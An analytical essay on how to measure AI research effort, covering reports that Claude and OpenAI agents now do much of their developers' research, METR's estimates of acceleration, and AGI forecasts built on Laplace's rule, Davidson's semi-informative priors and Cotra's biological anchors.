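Anthropic's broadest measure is an index of research automation. According to *Efficiency vs Capability*, Anthropic sorted its work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, meaning that Claude does it under human supervision. That figure was for August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic said its own models made the ratings, and it published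 only totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks are included.

The 26 percent is a share of tasks rather than labor, so it doesn't show how many researchers Claude replaces or how much work Claude does on those tasks. The weights are also a problem, because tasks that Claude takes over presumably need less staff time and will count for less if Anthropic updates the weights.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before.

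METR (2026) gives a formula for converting that eightfold increase into a gain in researchers' productivity. The formula combines coding with the rest of a researcher's job, so the gain depends on the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. In the simplest version, where the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, eight times the code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive if coding took half their time, and 1.7 times as productive if it took a quarter.

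OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

OpenAI also published the best available figures on agents' working time. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. A growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

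### Reasons to discount the reports

Evidence on how well agents do research by themselves is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in choosing what to try and in carrying it out. Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate. They also cite Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), who found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's. In developers' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they solved few of the complex debugging problems.

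People's impressions of their own productivity are unreliable. METR (2026) measured how AI affects the speed of experienced open-source programmers. In early 2025, their tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In a later study, programmers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 percent less, but both uncertainty ranges included no change. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helps most.

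Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

Faster coding can also move the delay to another step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, review became the constraint because people at Anthropic could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. More agents would have added little until review got faster.

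### Did development speed up?

The most direct evidence on AI labor is the pace of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes Anthropic's public risk report from August, which said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model in September, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

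METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, for 11 weeks between August and October and published its findings in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

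The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Applied to the increase from 1 to 1.9, that share gives a pace about 1.7 times the old one, so even METR's central figures fall slightly short of a doubling caused by AI.

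Outsiders can't check most of this, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

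A related dispute is over how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one the company had observed. It interprets that as about 40-fold and guesses that about 5-fold would be enough. If progress rises in proportion to research input, Anthropic's spending shares and an elasticity of 1 imply about 14-fold.

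The employees METR surveyed who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. On the same assumptions, that would make progress 1.9 times as fast, which matches METR's estimate. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the calculation relies on informal polls and on weights from a period when Anthropic was short of chips.

### Could AI labor sustain its own growth?

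AI labor differs from other inputs because research can increase its supply. Better methods produce more capable models and let the same chips run more of them, so the models can do more research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this loop would have to be for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps accelerating without any growth in compute or human staff.

Their calculation measures progress in points on Epoch AI's capability index. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so they assume that 1 percent more effort eventually yields 1 percent more efficiency. They also estimate that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. If a model that is one point better raises research effort by 15 percent, efficiency also rises by 15 percent, which adds about another point. If the increase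 in effort is more than 15 percent, each improvement is larger than the last, and if it is less, the improvements shrink unless other inputs grow.

To estimate how close Anthropic is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold productivity gain that its staff reported for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's models improved by about 16 points over the same period, so the gain works out at 9 percent per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be only 4 percent per point.

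The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they believe the return is rising. METR's newer survey is consistent with that. The 12-fold gain was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If the newest internal model is less than about 4.5 points better than Mythos 5, the return on the latest step would exceed 15 percent per point. That estimate would rest entirely on people's impressions of their own productivity, which have been wrong before.

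A second method suggests that agents would need a large part of the research budget to reach the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that one more index point is worth 15 to 30 percent more copies of the model. Research effort then rises by that percentage multiplied by agents' share of research spending. Agents would therefore need half of the budget at the high estimate and all of it at the low one. The estimates are several years old, and no developer has published agents' share of its research spending.

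*Efficiency vs Capability* also tests whether the loop could sustain itself. It concludes that AI is taking on new research tasks fast enough, but that the efficiency of running models is growing at only about the minimum rate needed. Its model produces runaway acceleration in 49 percent of simulations. According to the paper, this figure is not a probability, because the simulations draw their inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

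### What AI labor does to the measures

Headcount understates the effort of any developer that uses agents heavily. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers went from modest use of agents to more than three agent-workdays for each workday of their own, an increase that headcount would not have reflected.

Adding agents to the headcount can also lead to double counting. Suppose a laboratory spends $26 million on pay, $64 million on chips for experiments and $10 million on chips for agents. Its compute bill is $74 million, so counting the agents as researchers while keeping the full $74 million as compute counts the $10 million twice. The same mistake is easy to make with Anthropic's accounts, because the estimated $5.93 billion of research compute for the first half of 2026 already includes the company's own use of Claude.

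Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting agents' inference compute separately from human labor and experimental compute in the index of research input. The weights are shares of spending, so each dollar counts once. The method is sound in principle, but agents' share is changing too fast for it to give a precise answer. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started at 1 percent or less.

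Suppose a laboratory raises the share of its research spending that goes to agents from 0.1 to 10 percent. If its budget and prices stay the same, it uses 100 times as much agent compute. This increase adds about 0.5 percent to research input when weighted by the starting share, 58 percent when weighted by the final share, and about 26 percent when weighted by the average of the two.

A dollar measure counts the agents once with no adjustment, but it doesn't capture growth in what they can do. If running a model becomes three times as efficient, a fixed budget runs three times as many agents, and the dollar measure doesn't change.

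All of these corrections depend on how many human workers an agent equals, which nobody knows. OpenAI's figures give 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent-workday equals a human one, the organization's total labor is 4.1 times what its staff supply. If it is worth a tenth as much, total labor is only 1.31 times that amount.

Prices could be used to convert agents' work into researcher labor, since a developer has no reason to pay more for an agent's work than for the same work by a person. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. Anthropic's staff cost about $7,500 each per working day, including stock. If OpenAI's staff cost about the same, agents add around 8 percent to the median researcher's labor. The average is probably much higher, because the heaviest tenth of users each spend more than $7,000 a day, about the cost of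 another researcher. However, customer prices probably exceed what the computing costs OpenAI.

A trial would be better evidence than prices. Cunningham and colleagues note that experiments with randomly chosen research budgets would be cheaper if AI labor stood in for people. If a developer gave some teams extra people and others extra agents, it could also measure how many agents match one researcher.

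## What the choice of measure does to forecasts of AGI

Forecasters care how to count effort because they want to know when AGI will arrive. The comparison with Apollo invites a short argument:

1. AI developers are putting more effort into AGI than NASA put into Apollo.
2. Efforts on that scale tend to reach their goals.
3. So AGI is probably coming soon.

### Does AI's effort exceed Apollo's?

How AI compares with Apollo depends on the unit. The table compares one year of AI with the whole of Apollo, mostly using the estimates above. The research spending figure assumes that the leading developers together spend six to ten times as much as Anthropic, whose research budget is about $16 billion a year. For AI, the compute row uses a guess that the largest training run so far took a thousand times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. For Apollo, it assumes five mainframes, each running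 a million instructions a second nonstop for ten years.

| Unit | One year of AI | All of Apollo | AI ÷ Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, all capital spending of five firms | $800 billion | $309 billion | 2.6 |
| Dollars, research at the leading developers | $100–160 billion | $309 billion | 0.3–0.5 |
| Researcher-years at the leading developers | 21,000–35,000 | 365,000 | 0.06–0.1 |
| Person-years, suppliers included | 2.5 million | 1.55 million | 1.6 |
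| Compute | 3 × 10²⁶ operations (one training run) | about 10¹⁵ operations | about 200 billion |

Counting researchers makes AI look small beside Apollo, while counting operations makes it look enormous. The two rows that cover research are probably the closest to "effort toward AGI". In those rows, one year of AI falls short of Apollo, though at $100–160 billion a year the developers would match Apollo's total cost in two or three years.

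### Do efforts this large succeed?

Even if AI's effort were clearly larger than Apollo's, that would not show it was enough to reach AGI, because Apollo's $309 billion was the cost of reaching the Moon.

The belief that large efforts succeed also comes from a biased sample. *The Grand Challenges of the 21st Century* (Kalil 2012), a speech by a White House science official, lists the Moon landing and the Human Genome Project among goals that are "ambitious yet achievable". Such goals succeed partly because people chose them for being achievable. Fusion power is a less encouraging comparison, because governments have funded it since the 1950s without getting a working power plant.

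Governments and investors don't usually spend hundreds of billions of dollars on goals they think impossible, so heavy spending is still some evidence that informed people expect success. This evidence is weaker for AGI than it was for the Moon landing, because a data center can pay for itself by serving customers even if AGI never arrives.

Davidson's optimistic reading of the record of successful research fields is an even chance of success within 50 years of serious work. His conservative estimate, which tries to adjust for the failures missing from that record, is a 25 percent chance within 100 years.

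### A rule for forecasting from failure

A forecaster can also leave Apollo out and ask how much effort has gone into AGI without success. Suppose *n* attempts have all failed. If the forecaster began with no idea how hard the problem was, and so treated every chance of success per attempt as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the probability that the next attempt also fails.

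The chance that the next *m* attempts all fail is a product of such fractions:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the effort into ever smaller attempts makes the 1 negligible, so the rule becomes *m*/(*n* + *m*).

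This rule needs only the ratio of future to past effort, so a constant proportional error in counting cancels out. If a forecaster misses half of all researchers in every year, *n* and *m* are both halved and the answer is the same. Comparing AI's effort with Apollo's, however, requires getting the levels right.

That ratio still depends heavily on the unit:

- In calendar years, *n* is 70, because historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/80, or 12.5 percent.
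- In researcher-years, if the next decade brings as much research as all the years so far, *m* equals *n* and the chance is 50 percent. That takes growth of about 7 percent a year. At 11 percent, which Davidson inferred from the number of published papers, the chance is 65 percent.
- In raw compute, if the total grows fivefold a year, it will be almost 10 million times larger in ten years. The chance of AGI is then 99.99999 percent.

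Measuring effort in raw dollars gives a forecast closer to the one from compute than to the one from calendar years. Comparing the nearly $1.6 trillion invested in AI since 2013 with the roughly $8 trillion that remains of Van Nieuwerburgh's projection after 2026 gives a more than 80 percent chance of AGI by 2032. The two figures don't cover quite the same spending, but no reasonable correction would bring the result near the 12.5 percent that calendar years give.

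All of these calculations assume that nobody has built AGI yet. Under a loose enough definition, the count of failures would already have ended.

### Why compute needs multiples

The near certainty of AGI that comes from measuring effort in raw compute is a reason to doubt that unit. When a total grows fivefold a year, each year adds four fifths of the total reached by its end. The rule therefore gives an 80 percent chance of AGI in the next year, and it would have given the same chance in each earlier year of such growth. If that chance had been right, the probability of ten years in a row without AGI would have been about one in 10 million. Yet training compute grew at nearly this pace for more than a decade after 2010 without producing AGI.

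It is a mistake to treat every operation as an equally good attempt at AGI. Davidson found that counting absolute amounts of effort puts almost all the probability of success within one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That range is too narrow for someone who can't say whether AGI needs 10²⁸ or 10³⁸ operations. Counting multiples treats each tenfold increase as one more attempt of the same kind, whether it goes from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ or from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷.

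Davidson starts the count from what one dollar of computing bought in 1956. GPT-3 used almost 18 factors of ten more, of which eleven came from cheaper computing and nearly seven from spending $4.6 million instead of $1. Adding three for the years since 2020, the same guess as before, makes 21. If compute grew fivefold a year for a decade, that would add seven more, so the chance of AGI in that decade would be 7/(21 + 7), or 25 percent.

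| Assumption | Factors of ten so far | Next decade | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fivefold a year | 21 | 7.0 | 25% |
| Budgets stay flat and chips improve 49% a year per dollar | 21 | 1.7 | 8% |
| Effective compute, with efficiency growing threefold a year since 2012 | 28 | 11.8 | 30% |
| Compute grows fivefold a year, counting from 10²¹ FLOP | 5.5 | 7.0 | 56% |

Switching from compute to effective compute adds only five points, because efficiency gains increase past effort as well as future effort. The starting point matters much more. The last row starts at Davidson's estimate of the compute needed to run a human brain for two weeks, on the theory that nobody could have tested an AGI with less.

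If research has grown at a steady rate since 1956, each year has added the same number of 1 percent increases in total researcher-years. Counting these increases therefore gives a 12.5 percent chance of AGI in the next decade, the same as counting calendar years. It gives a higher chance only if growth speeds up.

### Davidson's forecasts

Even with a sensible unit, Laplace's rule starts out far too optimistic. It gives the first attempt a 50 percent chance, so someone using it in 1956 would have seen a 91 percent chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson replaces that 50 percent with a starting probability based on history. He prefers 1 in 300 for a year of research and allows anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

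With a starting probability of 1 in 300, the chance of success becomes *m*/(299 + *n* + *m*), as if the field had already failed for 299 extra years. This gives 16/379, or 4.2 percent, for the 16 years from 2020 to 2036. For the ten years from 2026, it gives 2.6 percent, about a fifth of the simple rule's 12.5 percent.

For researcher-years, he assumes that a typical research field grows 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. The forecast for a field growing at that rate is the same as when effort is measured in calendar years. AI research grows 11 percent a year, so it goes through about two and a half times as many 1 percent increases, which raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from about 4 percent to about 8 percent.

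Measuring effort in compute requires another conversion. Over seven years, algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition score 44-fold, or five and a half doublings of efficiency, while by his estimate total researcher-years roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of researcher-years as worth about five doublings of compute. He combines this with estimates of the computation that brains and evolution used and arrives at 15 percent.

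| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, counting from a recent start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in the largest training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The table shows Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. In the central column, changing the unit from the one in the top row to the one in the bottom row nearly quadruples the forecast. But the starting probability has a larger effect than the unit, because raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 increases the calendar-year forecast sixfold, from 1.5 to 8.9 percent.

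He combines the three units by giving each a 30 percent weight and leaving 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Because AGI hadn't arrived by 2020, he then lowers the weight of any unit that had made it look likely by then. For example, if a forecaster begins with equal weight on calendar years and on an aggressive compute forecast, this update cuts the weight on compute to 23 percent, and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 13 to about 8 percent.

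Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI was also 8 percent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and 20 percent by 2100. He calculated that the 2036 estimate should drop to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

Some of his inputs are now out of date. His lower assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million in 2036. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, which suggests that developers passed $100 million more than a decade early. His compute forecast would probably be higher if he redid it now, unless he expected growth to stall.

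### What critics said about it

A reader of Epoch AI's explainer called the framework "useless", arguing that a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning and so can't have a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that AI research isn't literally a series of independent attempts, but he defends the framework as a way of spreading probability over the total effort AGI might need. He adds that other reasonable ways of spreading it would probably change the forecast by less than a factor of two.

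He tested this against the most obvious objection, that AGI takes many steps and nobody could have built it in 1957. A model that requires several steps in order gives very low odds in the early years, but after about 50 years its yearly odds are within a factor of two of the simpler model's. The two end up close because the step-by-step model doesn't assume how many steps remain, and there may be only one. This is a decent reply, though anyone who believes several hard steps remain can reasonably give lower odds.

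Another worry is that the same method would give turning lead into gold a fairly high probability. Davidson answers that such goals would get a lower forecast because they would have a much earlier starting date, a lower starting probability, more weight on impossibility and hardly any current researchers. This answers the objection, but it also shows how much the forecast depends on judgment. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, complained about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to search for them.

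In the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a reader proposed counting people interested in AI timing instead of counting years. If the number of such people grows exponentially, a typical one lives about one doubling time before AGI, so someone asking the question today should expect AGI soon. This resembles the raw researcher-year calculation that gave 50 percent, and it has the same weakness, because someone using it 20 years ago would have expected AGI just as soon.

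The largest limitation is that Davidson deliberately leaves out everything about what AI systems can do, so that his result can serve as a starting point before anyone looks at the evidence. In 2021 he thought the state of the technology should lower the odds of AGI in the next few years, because the best systems were so far from it. That is much less obvious now that developers report AI doing a growing part of their research.

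### Cotra's forecast in effective compute

Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute a very capable system would need and when somebody could afford it, rather than counting past failures. Her target was "transformative AI", which she described in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast.

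Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, first estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. Since nobody had trained such a system, she based her estimates on biology. One hypothesis is that training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Another is that it takes as much as evolution needed to produce humans, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Her other hypotheses fall in between. She gave them all a combined probability of 90 percent and kept 10 percent for the chance that all of them were too low.

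She then projected three trends: the price of computing, developers' willingness to spend, and algorithmic efficiency, which each year lowers the amount of computing required. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of her estimates of required computing that a developer could afford by then. Her median forecast was 2052.

Cotra's forecast is in effective compute, with 2020 as the base year. Including efficiency is a flaw in a measure of effort, because efficiency is partly a result of research. It is much less of a problem here, because Cotra was measuring the distance to a threshold, and better methods shorten that distance. But including efficiency also makes her forecast depend on predicting how fast methods will improve.

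As a simplified example, suppose the largest training run starts at GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP and doubles every year. The table shows how many years after 2020 developers would reach each of three possible compute requirements for AGI.

| Compute needed with 2020 methods | Efficiency grows 30% a year | Efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 16 years | 8 years |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 28 years | 15 years |
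| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 42 years | 23 years |

Cotra's critics argue about these growth rates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, concludes that she was close on spending and the price of computing but assumed efficiency would grow about 30 percent a year when it grew about 200 percent, or threefold. She had warned that she had thought about this part least. The standard estimate for language models is also threefold a year, but it has a wide range, so the size of her error is less certain than its direction.

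Cotra had already revised her own forecast by then. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman 2022) reports the change in her median. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough, and faster progress than she had expected. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that she changed about five things and that none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Her forecast therefore moved in the right direction, but she did not directly correct that rate, which the later review found to be her most inaccurate number.

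Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the anchors. His main argument in the dispute, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews, was that the amount of computation biology used reveals little about what a differently designed machine would need. Cotra's wide range of anchors is a partial answer, because she doesn't rely on any one of them. But averaging several biological estimates doesn't help much if the true requirement has nothing to do with biology.

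The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked participants about some of the inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that they expected transformative AI later than the model predicts from their answers. They may have doubted that having enough compute is sufficient to build it, or they may not have thought through what their answers implied.

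### Objections to each clock

Calendar years don't measure research effort, which is a serious fault when that effort has multiplied within a few years. The fault matters mainly in periods like the present one, because calendar years are a fair summary of any input that has grown at a steady rate, and nobody can dispute the count.

When effort is measured in researcher-years, the question of whom to count matters less for forecasts than it did in the comparison with Apollo, because constant errors cancel out. AI agents are a bigger problem. At OpenAI, their work multiplied total research labor by 1.3 if an agent-workday is worth a tenth of a human one, and by 4.1 if the two are worth the same. If the whole field did the same and had otherwise been growing 11 percent a year, this year would contain between 1.3 and 3.6 times the usual number of attempts. A forecaster can report both ends of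 that range, but leaving agents out gives a number below it.

Measuring effort in dollars makes progress toward AGI look faster when chip sellers raise their margins, and it misses the extra computation that a dollar buys each year. Measuring percentage growth in spending removes the effect of a steady margin but not of a changing one. There is little reason to use dollars to forecast AGI, except to check whether anyone could afford the compute that a forecast requires.

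Compute has the opposite fault, since it can stay flat while research continues. The largest training runs barely grew in the year to early 2026, so Davidson's compute measure would have barely changed during a year of rapid progress. He would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but he used the largest run because it was easier to measure and forecast. Effective compute would still grow in such a year because it includes efficiency gains, but published estimates of those gains range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so the forecast depends on which estimate it uses.

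The same rule can be applied to Apollo, although the result can't show which clock is best. Suppose a forecaster in mid-1961 wanted the chance that NASA would land people on the Moon by 1969. Counting years since Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuel rocket in 1926 gives 8/43, or 19 percent. Scientists and engineers on NASA's programs had worked about 29,000 researcher-years by then and worked another 496,000 through 1968. Counting researcher-years instead gives 94 percent. Adding a hypothetical 200,000 researcher-years for earlier military rocket work would lower that to 68 percent.

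The 94 percent forecast gave the landing about five times the probability that the 19 percent forecast did. That would be decent evidence for measuring effort in researcher-years if someone had picked Apollo at random, but people compare AI with Apollo because Apollo succeeded. The 94 percent forecast also relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1961 knew how many engineers Congress would pay for.

The compute clock can't be tested even this way, because Apollo left no useful record of compute growing toward its success, and AGI, which does have such a record, hasn't been achieved. A forecaster could instead use narrower AI goals, such as beating the world champion at chess or Go, for which the date and the machine's computation are both roughly known. Those goals were easier than AGI, and people remember them because they were achieved, but they provide several cases to test against.
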